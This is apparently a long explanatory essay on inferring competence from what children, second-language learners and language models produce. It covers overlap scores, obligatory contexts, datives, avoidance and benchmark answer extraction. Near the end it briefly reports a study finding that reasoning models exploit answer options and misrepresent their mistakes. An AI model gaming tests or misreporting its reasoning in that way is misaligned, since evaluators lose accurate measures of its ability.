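Yang (2013), in *Ontogeny and phylogeny of language*, applied the formula to the speech of six American children, to the Brown Corpus and to three composite samples, which pooled the first 100, 300 or 500 phrases from each child. In the table, an age of 2;3 means two years and three months.

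| Sample | Ages | Phrases (S) | Nouns (N) | Expected overlap | Observed overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naomi | 1;1–5;1 | 884 | 349 | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Eve | 1;6–2;3 | 831 | 283 | 25.4% | 21.6% |
| Sarah | 2;3–5;1 | 2,453 | 640 | 28.8% | 29.2% |
| Adam | 2;3–4;10 | 3,729 | 780 | 33.7% | 32.3% |
| Peter | 1;4–2;10 | 2,873 | 480 | 42.2% | 40.4% |
| Nina | 1;11–3;11 | 4,542 | 660 | 45.1% | 46.7% |
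| First 100 from each child | up to 2;8 | 600 | 243 | 22.4% | 21.8% |
| First 300 from each child | up to 3;1 | 1,800 | 483 | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| First 500 from each child | up to 3;3 | 3,000 | 640 | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Brown Corpus | adult writers | 20,650 | 4,664 | 26.5% | 25.2% |

Every observed score is within four percentage points of the expected one. Yang measured the agreement with a concordance coefficient, which equals 1 only if two sets of numbers are identical, and obtained 0.977. He concluded that very young children's speech is consistent with a rule that freely combines determiners and nouns. He also reported that a model that only memorised adults' phrases scored lower than the children, and that Nim Chimpsky's signing scored well below the formula's predictions.

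The professional writers in the Brown Corpus have a lower overlap score than Nina, who was not yet four, so a low score need not mean a weak grasp of determiners. The difference comes from how often each noun occurs. Nina used each of her nouns almost seven times on average, and the writers used each of theirs about four and a half times. Across the ten samples, this average is almost perfectly correlated with the overlap score (0.986).

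Interpreting the overlap score of text produced by a language model would require the same kind of baseline. In *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) have since applied measures from child-language research to such models, using English determiners as their test case.

### Comparing the same nouns

Young children mostly use frequent nouns, which have more chances to appear with both "a" and "the". Pine and colleagues illustrate the problem with an idealised vocabulary of 20 nouns that follows Zipf's law, in which the most frequent noun occurs 20 times. The 20 nouns occur 3.6 times each on average, but the ten most frequent occur 5.9 times each. A child who knew only those ten would therefore tend to score higher on overlap than an adult who knew all 20, even if both used determiners in the same way. If she used them less flexibly than the adult,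 she might score the same, and the comparison would hide the difference.

They measured this effect in the Manchester Corpus, which contains 34 hours of recordings for each of 12 British children aged about two to three. To make sure that every noun could take both determiners, they used only the 1,053 nouns that the mothers, as a group, had used with both. The caregivers' overlap was 68% for nouns that their child also used with "a" or "the", and 35% for the other nouns. The gap remained in samples of only 100 phrases, where overlap averaged 29% and 7%.

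This is a serious problem for Valian's first comparison, in which the mothers used about twice as many different nouns as the children. It also means the Brown Corpus, which has five to 16 times as many nouns as any of the six children's samples, does not show how adults use the words that toddlers know. But it does not undermine Yang's formula, which accounts for the number of different nouns. The children's scores matched its predictions for their own vocabularies.

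Pine and colleagues then compared children and caregivers on the same nouns. They divided each child's recordings into five phases, which ended when the child had used 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 different nouns with "a" or "the". For each noun the child had used, they randomly drew the same number of uses from the caregiver's speech, and they repeated this 100 times. They left out nouns that occurred only once.

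The children's overlap was 34% in the first phase and 28% in the fifth, compared with 49% and 46% for the caregivers. The children scored 14 to 18 percentage points lower than the caregivers in every phase, and all five differences were statistically significant. The phases contain different nouns, so the fall from 34% to 28% does not mean that the children became less flexible.

Pine and colleagues tested whether the children became more flexible by following a fixed set of nouns. They compared each child's first phase with all her later recordings, using only nouns that she and her caregiver had both used at least twice in each period, and equalised the number of uses of each noun. The children's overlap rose from 37% to 50%, with increases in 11 of the 12 children, while the caregivers' stayed at 51%. The children had caught up with their caregivers on these early nouns, although the five-phase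 comparison suggests that they still used newer nouns less flexibly.

This is the best evidence on the constructivist side, because it compares the same children using the same nouns. A child who had the full category from the start should not have improved. But the statistical support is modest. The test of whether the children changed more than their caregivers gave a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

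Pine and colleagues' sampling method may also have put the children at a disadvantage. A child produces few phrases early on, so the researchers would usually have had to use nearly all of them, whereas they drew a few uses at random from the larger samples. If a child says "a ball" four times in one game, those four uses are almost certain to count together against her overlap score. Four random draws from everything her mother said about balls are likely to come from different conversations. The child's later speech is also a larger sample, so random drawing would break up its repetitions too, and her score could rise without any change in what she knew. How much this matters depends on how often children repeat the same phrase. Researchers could test it by drawing the mothers' uses in unbroken runs instead.

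Pine and colleagues themselves mention two other explanations. The first is that children may talk about each noun in a narrower range of situations than adults do, which would reduce their overlap even if they had the category. They find this plausible for the gap between children and adults, but less so for the children's improvement within a year. The second is that children may have the category from the start but wait for evidence from the speech around them before using it freely with a particular noun. This is hard to distinguish from a gradually developing category using recordings of spontaneous speech, because both lead to cautious use at first and freer use later.

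### What a good fit can show

Yang's calculation shows that a low overlap score is evidence against a category only if it is lower than expected for the sample. Pine and colleagues accept this but dispute whether the close fit shows that the youngest children have the category.

They were responding to the 2010 manuscript, in which the recordings of individual children covered 27 months on average and in two cases continued to age five. One of their objections is that no current theory predicts a difference from adults at that age, and that the later speech could hide a difference in the earlier speech. The 2013 article uses the same six children and age ranges, so the objection still applies to Naomi, Sarah, Adam and Nina. It applies much less to Peter, whose recordings end at two years ten months, and hardly at all to Eve, whose recordings end at two years three months. Eve's score is also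 the furthest below the prediction, by 3.8 percentage points.

The composite samples, which already appeared in the 2010 manuscript, partly answer the objection, since even the largest contains nothing a child said after the age of three years and three months. They fit the formula very well. But pooling can create overlap that no single child showed. If Adam only says "a ball" and Eve only says "the ball", the composite child uses "ball" with both. Suppose six children each used a noun with just one determiner, picked at random with a 2/3 chance of "the" and a 1/3 chance of "a". The pooled sample would show both determiners for that noun 91% of the time. Real children hear similar phrases and would agree more often, so the distortion is probably smaller. Still, separate results for each child's first few hundred phrases would have been more convincing.

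Another objection is that the children's nouns do not follow Zipf's law closely enough. In all six children's samples, the frequencies of the ten most common nouns fall less steeply than the law predicts. If these nouns take up fewer of the phrases than the formula assumes, other nouns have more chances to overlap, and the expected score should be higher. Yang reports that the law fits the children's nouns well overall. The formula also ignores the fact that many nouns occur more often with one article than the other ("the bathroom" is more common than "a bathroom"). This lowers the overlap of even a competent speaker, so the expected score should be lower. The expected scores could therefore be close to the children's actual scores partly because the two errors cancel out.

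Even if all of Yang's assumptions were correct, a good fit would not rule out the possibility that a child was slightly less than fully productive. Constructivists claim only that two-year-olds combine words less freely than adults do. If every speaker in Yang's table had scored 5% below the expected value, so that an expected 40% became 38%, the concordance coefficient would still have been about 0.98, the same as Yang obtained. With a shortfall of 10%, it would have been just over 0.9. Much of the agreement comes from large differences in how often each sample repeats its nouns, and a partly productive speaker's scores would also rise and fall with those differences.

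The 2013 article does not calculate how often the test would detect partial productivity, but the formula allows a rough estimate. If Eve could use only nine out of ten of her nouns with both determiners, and frequent nouns were no more likely to be restricted than rare ones, her expected score would fall from 25.4% to 22.9%. Under the model, scores from a sample like hers vary by chance with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so a conventional significance test would detect the restriction only about a quarter of the time.

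The test is much better at detecting large deficits. In the first phase of the Manchester comparison, the children's overlap was about 30% lower than their caregivers'. If Eve had fallen short of the formula by the same proportion, she would have scored about 18%, and a single sample the size of hers would usually have shown it. She scored 21.6%, between that figure and the prediction for full productivity. The first composite sample would have scored about 16% with such a deficit but scored 21.8%. So Yang's results count against a deficit as large as the one Pine and colleagues found, provided that neither the pooling nor the departures from Zipf's law distorted them much.

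Later studies have tried to measure when and how far children become productive, instead of testing only for full productivity. *Using computational modeling to validate the onset of productive determiner noun combinations* (2024) is about when children begin to combine determiners and nouns productively. In *The emergence of an abstract grammatical category in children's early speech*, Meylan, Frank and colleagues treated productivity as a matter of degree and found that many of the corpora used in this dispute are too small to show which side is right.

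## Freedom to choose among correct forms

English speakers say "the bathroom" much more often than "a bathroom", but they say "a bath" more often than "the bath". Yang, who gives these examples, thinks such preferences have little to do with grammar and "only mirror life". People usually have a particular bathroom in mind, but it doesn't matter to them which bath they take. Anyone who says "the bathroom" could also say "a bathroom", but may have no reason to for weeks.

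Yang reports that a noun appears about 2.5 times as often with one determiner as with the other. At that ratio, 5/7 of a noun's uses have the more common determiner and 2/7 have the other, so the chance that n uses include both is 1 − (5/7)^n − (2/7)^n. This is 41% for two uses, 61% for three and 73% for four, compared with 50%, 75% and 88% for a noun that appears equally often with each. A researcher who wants a 95% chance of hearing both determiners needs nine uses of the noun, compared with six if the determiners are equally common and 29 if the ratio is nine to one.

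Chance may explain some of the factor of 2.5, if it includes nouns used only a few times. A noun that occurs three times has to split three to none or two to one, even if the speaker has no preference. But some preferences, such as the one for "the bathroom", are clearly real.

### Forms that a sentence requires

A missing form is much better evidence when no other form would have been correct. In *A First Language* (1973), the psychologist Roger Brown called the places where a form is required "obligatory contexts". After "two", for example, an English noun normally needs a plural ending, so "two dog" is an error that a researcher can count. Brown followed 14 small words and endings, including the plural "-s" and the "-ing" of "running", in the speech of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah. He counted a form as acquired when a child supplied it in at least 90% of its obligatory contexts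 in three successive samples. Because he measured how often children add the "-s" when it is needed, he did not need to know how often they talk about more than one dog.

A researcher can therefore learn a lot from a few omissions. If a child supplies the plural ending 90% of the time, and each use is independent, there is only a 1% chance that she will leave it out on both of two occasions. But if she knows an optional form and chooses it on only 5% of the occasions when it would be correct, there is a 60% chance that she will not use it on any of ten such occasions.

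A singular noun like "ball" needs a determiner, but the speaker can choose which one. If a child says "I want ball", adding "a", "the", "my" or "that" would correct the error, and the sentence alone does not show which she should have used. A researcher can easily count missing determiners, but to count missing uses of "the", the researcher would need to know what both the child and her listener had in mind.

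Scores for obligatory contexts can also be too high, because they ignore uses of a form where it does not belong. In 1975 Judy Wagner-Gough and Evelyn Hatch described a five-year-old Iranian boy who was learning English and used "-ing" for almost everything, including past events, plans for the future and commands ("Sitting down like that!"). He would have scored well on "-ing" in the contexts that require it, although he had not learned what it means. To detect this, a researcher has to count incorrect uses as well as omissions.

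Speakers also have some control over whether an obligatory context arises. A child who is unsure of plurals can point at the dogs or talk about them one at a time. If she does this consistently, she will make no plural errors, and her score will rest on very few attempts.

### Two ways to give somebody a book

English speakers can say "gave her the book" (the double-object form) or "gave the book to her" (the prepositional form). Linguists call this choice the dative alternation. Both forms are grammatical and mean roughly the same, so a speaker who uses only one of them is not making an error.

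The choice is nevertheless quite predictable. For *Predicting the Dative Alternation* (2005), Bresnan, Cueni and colleagues collected 2,360 examples from recorded American telephone conversations and labelled each for 14 features that might affect the choice. Speakers tended to put pronouns before nouns, short phrases before long ones, people before things, and whatever they had already mentioned before anything new. Both "gave her the book" and "gave it to a woman I met on the train" follow this pattern.

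Bresnan and colleagues combined the features in a logistic regression, a statistical model that weights each feature and converts the total into a probability. They fitted it to 2,000 of the examples and tested it on the other 360, repeating this with 100 random divisions of the data. The model predicted 92% of the unseen choices correctly, and 94% when it also included the verb and its sense (paying money is different from paying attention). Always guessing the more common form, the double object, would have been right 79% of the time. The effects of the main features remained when Bresnan and colleagues allowed for differences between the 424 speakers.

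Linguists have mistaken a strong preference for an impossibility. Several claimed that English allows "That movie gave me the creeps" but not "That movie gave the creeps to me", and they built theories of verb meaning on such contrasts. Bresnan and colleagues searched the web and found many examples of the second form, such as "give the creeps to people who hate spiders". English speakers prefer to put a long recipient phrase like "people who hate spiders" last, but the linguists had tested the form with "me", a short pronoun that strongly favours the other order. Some web examples may be slips, but these sound natural and follow the same pattern as ordinary datives.

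Language models have similar preferences. Transformers, the type of network behind most current models, can predict the choices in the telephone conversations with about 93% accuracy, without anyone labelling the features for them. To find out where such preferences come from, Qing Yao and colleagues trained small models on text in which they had altered or removed the datives (*Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences in Language Models*, 2025). The models still tended to put short phrases first, though less strongly, so they must have learned part of the preference from other kinds of sentences. If a model rarely produces a particular dative, the reason may therefore be a general word-order preference rather than a gap in what it has learned about the verb.

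### When a missing dative means something

Young children choose between the two forms in much the same way as adults. *A statistical model of the grammatical choices in child production of dative sentences* (de Marneffe, Grimm and colleagues, 2012) analysed 530 sentences with "give" and "show" from seven children aged two to four. The children's choices depended on the length of each phrase, whether it was a pronoun, and which form they or an adult had used in the previous ten turns. Age made no significant difference. The paper's model correctly predicted the form in 91% of 57 new sentences, including some with the verb "bring" and some from two other children, compared with 68% for always guessing the more common form.

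The model gives the probability of the prepositional form as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a sum of weights that starts at −1.37. Each word in the phrase for the thing given subtracts 0.58, and each word in the phrase for the recipient adds 1.01. Using a pronoun for the thing adds 3.13, and using one for the recipient subtracts 1.44. Suppose that the thing has already come up in the conversation and that nobody has used a dative recently. If a child asks someone to give her a cookie, using the phrases "me" and "a cookie", z is −2.96 and the chance that she uses the prepositional form is 5%. If she asks someone to give "it" to "Daddy", z is 2.19 and the chance is 90%.

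One of the seven children, Naomi, produced 13 double-object datives and no prepositional ones at the ages of two and three. At four she produced five double-object datives and three prepositional ones. One could conclude that she learned the prepositional form at about four. The other six children used it in 25% of their datives at the ages of two and three. If Naomi had used it at the same rate, the chance of none in 13 would have been only 2%.

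But this calculation treats all 13 sentences as equally good opportunities for the prepositional form. If they were all like "give me a cookie", a child who knew both forms would have had about an even chance of producing no prepositional datives. One of Naomi's actual sentences was "she gives them some broth without any bread". The recipient is a pronoun and the thing given is five words long, so the chance of the prepositional form under the model is about 1%. That sentence is almost no evidence about whether she knew the prepositional form. Her record at two and three is consistent with her not knowing it, but also with her knowing it and having little reason to use it.

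A researcher can improve on a simple count of opportunities by estimating, for each one, how likely a child who knew both forms would be to choose the missing one. The chance that such a child would never use it is the product of the chances of not using it each time. With 50 sentences like "give me a cookie", that chance is about 8%. Just three opportunities to say something like "give it to Daddy" can be better evidence that the child doesn't know the form, because the chance of never using it falls to 0.1%.

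This method depends on a good model of the choice. De Marneffe and colleagues had enough data for only two verbs, and they fitted the weights to all seven children together, allowing only for each child's overall preference for one form. A child with an unusual habit, such as always putting the recipient first, might know both forms and still make choices that differ from the model's predictions.

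### Learners who make few errors

People learning a second language also often choose one correct form over another because they find the other difficult. Schachter (1974), in *An Error in Error Analysis*, showed how this can mislead a researcher who counts only errors. She examined relative clauses, such as "who speaks English" in "the woman who speaks English", in 50 English compositions from each of four groups of learners, and compared them with those in Americans' writing.

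| First language | Relative clauses written | Share with errors | Number with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (American) | 173 | 0% | 0 |
| Japanese | 63 | 8% | 5 |
| Chinese | 76 | 12% | 9 |
| Arabic | 154 | 20% | 31 |
| Persian | 174 | 25% | 43 |

The Japanese speakers ranked best among the learners by errors alone, and the Persian speakers ranked worst. But the Japanese speakers wrote only 63 relative clauses, while the Persian speakers wrote 174, almost exactly as many as the Americans. Persian and Arabic put a relative clause after the noun, as English does, while Chinese and Japanese put it before the noun. Schachter concluded that the Chinese and Japanese speakers avoided English relative clauses because they found them harder.

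Dividing the errors by the number of attempts does not solve the problem, because the Japanese speakers' error rate was also the lowest. A learner who writes relative clauses only when she is sure of them will get few of them wrong. To write as many as the Persian speakers did, the Japanese speakers would have needed another 111. If they had got about a third of these wrong, the two groups would have had the same error rate. Nobody can tell from the compositions how they would have done.

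In 1977 Howard Kleinmann pointed out that people can be said to avoid a structure only if they know it. Otherwise, they leave it out because of ignorance. He compared Arabic speakers' use of four English structures, including the passive, with that of Spanish and Portuguese speakers, after checking that all of them understood the structures. The groups still differed in how much they used the structures, in ways related to their first languages, so he could attribute the differences to choice. His check was reasonable, but understanding a passive sentence is easier than producing one, so some of his learners may have understood the passive without being able to form it reliably.

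Kamimoto, Shimura and Kellerman (1992), in *A second language classic reconsidered*, applied similar reasoning to Schachter's study and concluded that her figures neither prove nor disprove avoidance. They objected that she had given too little detail about her methods. They also argued that a researcher needs to know how the structure works in the learners' first language, including how often and for what purposes people use it, and needs a way to tell whether the learners already know it in the second language. For instance, if Japanese speakers use relative clauses less often in Japanese, they might use fewer in English out of habit, without finding them hard. Shorter compositions or different topics could also reduce the number.

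These objections weaken Schachter's explanation but not her warning about error counts. Whether the Japanese speakers avoided relative clauses, did not know them or did not need them, five errors in 63 attempts do not show that they had mastered the structure.

Later researchers studied phrasal verbs such as "come in" and "let down", which usually have a one-word alternative ("enter", "disappoint"). A learner who always chooses the single word makes no mistake. Hebrew has no phrasal verbs, and Hebrew-speaking learners of English tend to prefer the single word, especially when the meaning of the phrasal verb is hard to guess from its parts. This could be because Hebrew lacks such verbs or because the verbs are difficult for everyone. Batia Laufer and Stig Eliasson tested these explanations in 1993 by giving translation and multiple-choice tests to advanced learners whose first language was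 Swedish, which has phrasal verbs, and comparing them with Hebrew speakers. The difference between the first language and English was the only factor that consistently predicted avoidance of phrasal verbs.

But similarity can also make learners avoid a correct form. In 1989 Jan Hulstijn and Elaine Marchena found that Dutch speakers rejected some English phrasal verbs that closely resembled Dutch ones, probably because they did not believe another language could have such odd expressions. A researcher who saw only these learners' compositions might have thought they had never come across these verbs.

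### Typical and maximum performance

The psychologist Lee Cronbach drew a more general version of this distinction between tests of maximum performance, which measure how well people can do when they try their best, and tests of typical performance, which measure what they usually do. An arithmetic exam is the first kind and a personality questionnaire is the second. Researchers often use recordings of a child at play, which capture typical performance, to answer questions about the child's maximum performance.

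Typical and maximum performance can differ considerably even on a simple task. In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli studied how quickly and accurately supermarket cashiers processed groceries. They measured typical performance from records of the cashiers' ordinary work, and maximum performance by asking them to do their best on a standard set of items. The correlation between typical and maximum speed was below 0.4 among experienced cashiers, and lower still among new ones. At a correlation of 0.4, one measure accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. Some of the mismatch may be measurement error, because a short test is less reliable than weeks of records. Still, a manager would have learned little about which cashiers could work fastest from watching them on a normal day, or about which ones usually worked fast from the test.

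Sackett and his colleagues proposed that people show their maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep up the effort for only a short time. A two-year-old playing with her mother meets none of these conditions, and she may not accept the instruction even if a researcher gives it.

Asking language learners for their best possible performance can even make matters worse. A student who wants a good mark for her composition has good reason to leave out relative clauses if she is unsure of them. She is trying to avoid errors, not to show everything she can say. A test of maximum performance has to make clear which ability it is meant to bring out.

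### Uniform answers from language models

Language models often give nearly the same answer every time, even when many other answers would do. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two main groups, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

None of these answers is an error, since each request was for a single metaphor and a river is an acceptable one. The models also had no record of their other answers, so they could not have detected the repetition. Someone who tells the same joke to 50 different groups of guests may know plenty of others, and the models may likewise be able to produce other metaphors.

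A different request can bring out more variety. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues asked a model for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this method made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from a direct request, by their measure, and more capable models tended to benefit more. They did not retrain the models, so the models must already have been able to produce the additional answers.

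Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the uniformity to training models on human ratings. People who compare two answers tend to prefer the more familiar-sounding one, even if the other is just as good. Training on their ratings makes the model give the most typical answer more often. If they are right, training has changed which answers the model tends to give more than which answers it can give, just as living in a house with one bathroom affects how often a person says "a bathroom" more than their ability to say it.

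*NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark for variety, reached a less favourable conclusion. It tested 20 leading models and found that they produced much less variety than human writers, and that larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. It too got more variety by changing the request, for example by showing a model its earlier answers and asking for a different one, but it still concluded that current models fundamentally lack diversity.

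The two conclusions are compatible if they concern different abilities. A model that lists five good jokes on request can produce different jokes, but it may still be unable to vary its answers across separate conversations, where it can't see what it has said before. The first ability is enough for a writer who wants several ideas to choose from, but a researcher who uses a model to imitate a thousand survey respondents, one at a time, needs the second. A varied list doesn't show that the model has this second ability, and neither do the probabilities it states. It may give a joke a probability of 10% in a list and almost never tell that joke when asked for just one.

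More variety is also easy to get if quality does not matter, since random words are extremely varied. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked that their method did not make the models less accurate or less safe. The increase they found is a minimum for what the models can do, because another request might produce more variety. The researchers who studied the cashiers knew what working as fast as possible would mean, but nobody knows how many different metaphors about time a model could write. If a model compares time to a river in 50 responses in a row, that is poor evidence that it could write only that metaphor.

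## Outputs that cannot be classified

Schachter's learners wrote their relative clauses, so she could count them without first working out what they had said. A researcher studying a two-year-old has to transcribe the speech and then code it. In Rowland and Fletcher's study of Lara's questions, a trained transcriber typed up the tapes in ordinary spelling and marked every utterance that was incomplete, imitated, repeated or part of a routine such as a nursery rhyme. An utterance counted as an imitation or repetition if Lara or somebody else had said all or part of it within the last five turns and the last ten seconds. Rowland then checked the transcripts.

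Fewer than 5% of the 3,121 interpretable utterances were questions of the kind the researchers wanted. They excluded questions that were partly unintelligible, unfinished or quoted, and any imitations they could identify. They also excluded questions about the subject of a sentence, such as "who's coming?", because the family's diary did not record these consistently. Nobody could check the diary, since there was no recording to compare it with.

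Whether to exclude an output depends on what the researcher wants to know. If a child repeats a question she has just heard from her mother, the repetition is poor evidence that she can form questions, but it may be good evidence of how she pronounces them.

The researcher then codes each remaining utterance by assigning it to a category. Rowland and Fletcher coded a question with a missing determiner, like "where's ball?", as correct, because the mistake does not involve how English forms questions. They coded "where he go?" as an omission (of "does" or "is") but "where he goes?" as an inversion error, on the theory that the child had failed to move the tense from the verb to the front of the sentence. Someone who rejected that theory could code both as omissions, and might then find a lower rate of inversion errors in the same transcript.

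### Unintelligible and ambiguous utterances

Rowland and Fletcher could not fully code questions like "why is the doctor make your tummy better?". The child may have meant "is making" and left off the "-ing", or she may have meant "does make" and picked the wrong auxiliary. The question is wrong on either reading, so it belongs in the total number of errors, but nobody can tell whether to count it as an error with "be" or with "do".

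When an utterance is unintelligible because the child's mouth was full, the coder doesn't know whether it was right or wrong, and a better microphone might have helped. Every word of the question about the doctor is clear, so a better microphone would not help the coder classify it, but the child's other utterances might. If she often drops "-ing" and never otherwise confuses "is" with "does", the first reading is more likely. Correct utterances can be ambiguous too. "I cut it" could be about the present or the past, so it is no evidence about whether a child can form the past tense.

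Determiners are especially hard to classify because English speakers hardly pronounce them. Young children often put an indistinct vowel, which linguists call a filler syllable, before a noun, as in "uh ball". The vowel could be "a", which adults also pronounce "uh". It could also be "the" without its consonant, or a sound the child adds for rhythm with no determiner in mind.

How a transcriber writes unclear syllables can change a child's overlap score considerably. Suppose a child uses 20 nouns with a clear "a" or "the", five of them with both, so her overlap is 25%. Four of the other nouns occur with a clear "the" and, elsewhere, after an "uh". If the transcriber writes each "uh" as "a", her overlap rises to 45%. This 20-percentage-point rise is larger than the gap Pine and colleagues found between children and their caregivers. Leaving out the unclear syllables would probably remove more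 cases of "a", which is only a vowel, than of "the", whose consonant makes it easier to recognise, and so make the child look less flexible than she is.

### Contrasts that adults do not hear

A transcriber who hears "uh ball" knows there is a problem. But adults can also hear two different sounds the child makes as one familiar sound, and then they have no reason to mark anything as unclear.

English speakers distinguish "d" from "t" mainly by voice onset time, the delay between releasing the consonant and starting to vibrate the vocal folds. At the start of a stressed syllable, the delay is typically up to 20 milliseconds for "d" and at least 40 for "t". In 1980 Marlys Macken and David Barton published measurements of this delay in four children learning American English, whom they had recorded every two weeks from the age of about one and a half. They proposed that children go through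 three stages. In the first, the delays are short for both consonants. In the second, the delays for "t" are longer than those for "d", but both are still so short that adults hear "d". Macken and Barton did not think they could hear the difference themselves. In the third stage, the delays resemble an adult's.

Linguists call this a covert contrast, and Eckman, Iverson and Song (2015) report that the 1980 study generally gets the credit for discovering it in children. That study included only four children, but later researchers have found covert contrasts between other sounds too. Hitchcock and Koenig (2021), in *Adult perception of stop consonant voicing in American-English-learning toddlers*, mention that Hitchcock, an experienced speech-language pathologist, had selected toddlers for an earlier project because she could not hear a contrast in their speech, but measurements showed that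 four of them were producing one.

Hitchcock and Koenig also had 20 graduate students listen to recordings of two-year-olds. In one experiment, when a child was trying to say a word with "t" but the delay was under 20 milliseconds, the students labelled the sound "t" only 15% of the time. When the delay was between 20 and 30 milliseconds, they identified both "t" and "d" better than chance, apparently because the children's speech contained other cues, such as pitch. However, the students were concentrating on one consonant at a time, which is easier than transcribing an hour of play.

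Familiarity with a child can also help listeners classify sounds. In 1982 Edith Maxwell and Gary Weismer described a boy of nearly four who seemed to replace 20 different consonants and consonant clusters with "d". His average delay before voicing was 9 milliseconds in words that really begin with "d", 24 in words with other voiced sounds and 34 in words with voiceless sounds such as "t". Listeners who did not know him mostly heard "d" throughout. The student clinicians who had worked with him heard "t" more often than "d" in the voiceless words.

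A coder would confidently count this boy's "t" words as errors, so a researcher could not detect the problem from the number of excluded utterances. To find the contrast, the researcher has to measure the sounds or let listeners give more finely graded answers. In 2010 Benjamin Munson and colleagues asked adults to place children's consonants on a line between "s" and "th" instead of choosing one, and the adults gave intermediate ratings to intermediate sounds. A measured difference shows that the child treats the two groups of words differently, but not that the child can produce a "t" that other people will understand. Whether the child "has" the contrast therefore depends on which of these abilities the researcher means.

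### What happens when researchers drop the unclear cases

Suppose a coder has 100 outputs and finds 60 correct, 10 wrong and 30 impossible to classify. Dropping the 30 leaves 60 correct out of 70, or 86%. The true rate for all 100 outputs could be anywhere from 60%, if all 30 were wrong, to 90%, if all 30 were correct, so 86% is near the top of the possible range.

If a share c of the outputs is correct and a share u is unclassifiable, the true rate lies between c and c + u. The economist Charles Manski has developed bounds of this kind for surveys in which some people do not answer. Unlike sampling error, this range does not shrink as the sample grows. If 60% of outputs are correct and 30% are unclassifiable, the true rate could be anywhere from 60 to 90%, whether there are 100 outputs or 10,000. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, because the sampled outputs may not be typical of the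 speaker.

Excluding unclassifiable outputs does not distort the estimate if they are correct about as often as the others. This is plausible if a passing lorry drowned out some of the child's words, because the noise is unrelated to whether she made a mistake. It is much less plausible if she mumbles when she is unsure, or if the coder can recognise a garbled sentence only when it resembles a correct one.

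For example, suppose that 75 of 100 outputs are correct, and that the coder can classify 80% of the correct ones but only 40% of the wrong ones. The coder will then record 60 correct and 10 wrong. Excluding the unclassified outputs raises the ratio of correct to wrong from 3:1 to 6:1, because correct outputs were twice as likely to be classified. A child who learned to speak more clearly could also seem to get worse at grammar, if the coder could now recognise more of her errors.

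The easiest improvement is to report how many outputs were unclassifiable, so that readers can work out the range themselves. A researcher can also pick some of these outputs at random and examine them more closely, perhaps by watching the video or asking the child's mother. If five out of ten turn out to be correct, the best estimate is that 15 of the 30 are, which gives an overall rate of 75%. Ten is a small sample, but using it is better than assuming that the unclear cases resemble the clear ones. Even the mother may not be able to resolve an ambiguous sentence like the one about the doctor.

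### Extracting an answer from free text

A language model's output needs no transcription, but an evaluator with thousands of responses usually relies on a program to find the answer in each one. Even in a multiple-choice test, the model may write several paragraphs before choosing an option.

The simplest program searches for a fixed pattern, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. Suppose the correct option is C and a model writes, "B is tempting, but the enzyme needs zinc, so it must be the third one." A strict pattern matches nothing, and a looser one that matches the first standalone capital letter returns B. Either way the model loses the point, although a human reader can see that it chose C.

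Another method is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of its response and take the most probable letter as its answer, regardless of what the model goes on to write. This always produces an answer, but it may not be the one the model would have reached after working through the problem.

Evaluators can also use a second language model to read the response. *xFinder* (2024) introduced a model trained to do this and explicitly defined what it should look for. The response must contain a unique passage that gives the final answer on its own ("C"), in a phrase that introduces it ("the final answer is C"), or in a rewording of the question as a statement ("the enzyme needs zinc"). A response that settles on B in one paragraph and C in the next therefore has no single answer to extract.

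*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) compared all three methods with human annotators' judgements. The traditional methods often made models look less capable than they were. Language models were better at reading free text but made systematic errors. Some missed contradictions within a response, and some worked out the question themselves and reported an answer that the tested model had not given. The second error is worrying because it can turn a failure into a success. The study tested only models with one to eight billion parameters, which are tiny by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models may follow format instructions more reliably, so these results don't show how large the errors are today.

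Evaluators commonly count a response as wrong if the program finds no answer in it. In the example with 100 outputs, this gives a score of 60%, the bottom of the range, whereas a child-language researcher who excluded the unclear cases would report 86%. The choice can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model gives 70 correct answers, 25 wrong ones and five that the program cannot read, while another gives 66 correct, 14 wrong and 20 unreadable. The first model scores higher (70% against 66%) if unreadable answers count as wrong, and lower (74% against 83%) if the evaluator drops them. In 2024 Norah Alzahrani and colleagues found that small changes to popular benchmarks, such as reordering the options or selecting the answer differently, could move a model by up to eight places in the rankings.

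These responses still exist in full, and many are clear to a human reader, like the one about zinc. An evaluator who reads a random sample of the unclassified responses can therefore narrow the range far more easily than someone with an old tape of a mumbling child. Some responses will have no valid answer because the model chose two options, rejected every option or ran out of space before it finished.

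A response can be easy to classify and still reveal little about what the model did. Molfese and colleagues found that instructing a model to reply with a single letter makes its answer easier to extract but can make the answer worse, because the model has less room to reason. Showing the model answer options can also inflate its score. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, presented at ICML in 2026, compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without answer options. Reasoning models sometimes scored much higher when they could see the options, because they could work backwards from them or eliminate unlikely ones. When these models chose a wrong option, it often misrepresented the mistake they had made.

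If a question has no answer options, the program has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes using a language model to do this on HLE-Diamond, a test of 1,000 difficult questions. This kind of grader can accept "one half" for "0.5", but evaluators need to compare its decisions with people's, as they would for an extractor.

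### Declining and guessing

"I don't know" is hard to score because the model has not given a correct answer but may be able to. It may be unsure, or its developers may have trained it to be cautious. Guessing, by contrast, hides gaps in a model's knowledge. A model that can answer 60 out of 100 questions and guesses at random among four options for the rest will score 70 on average.

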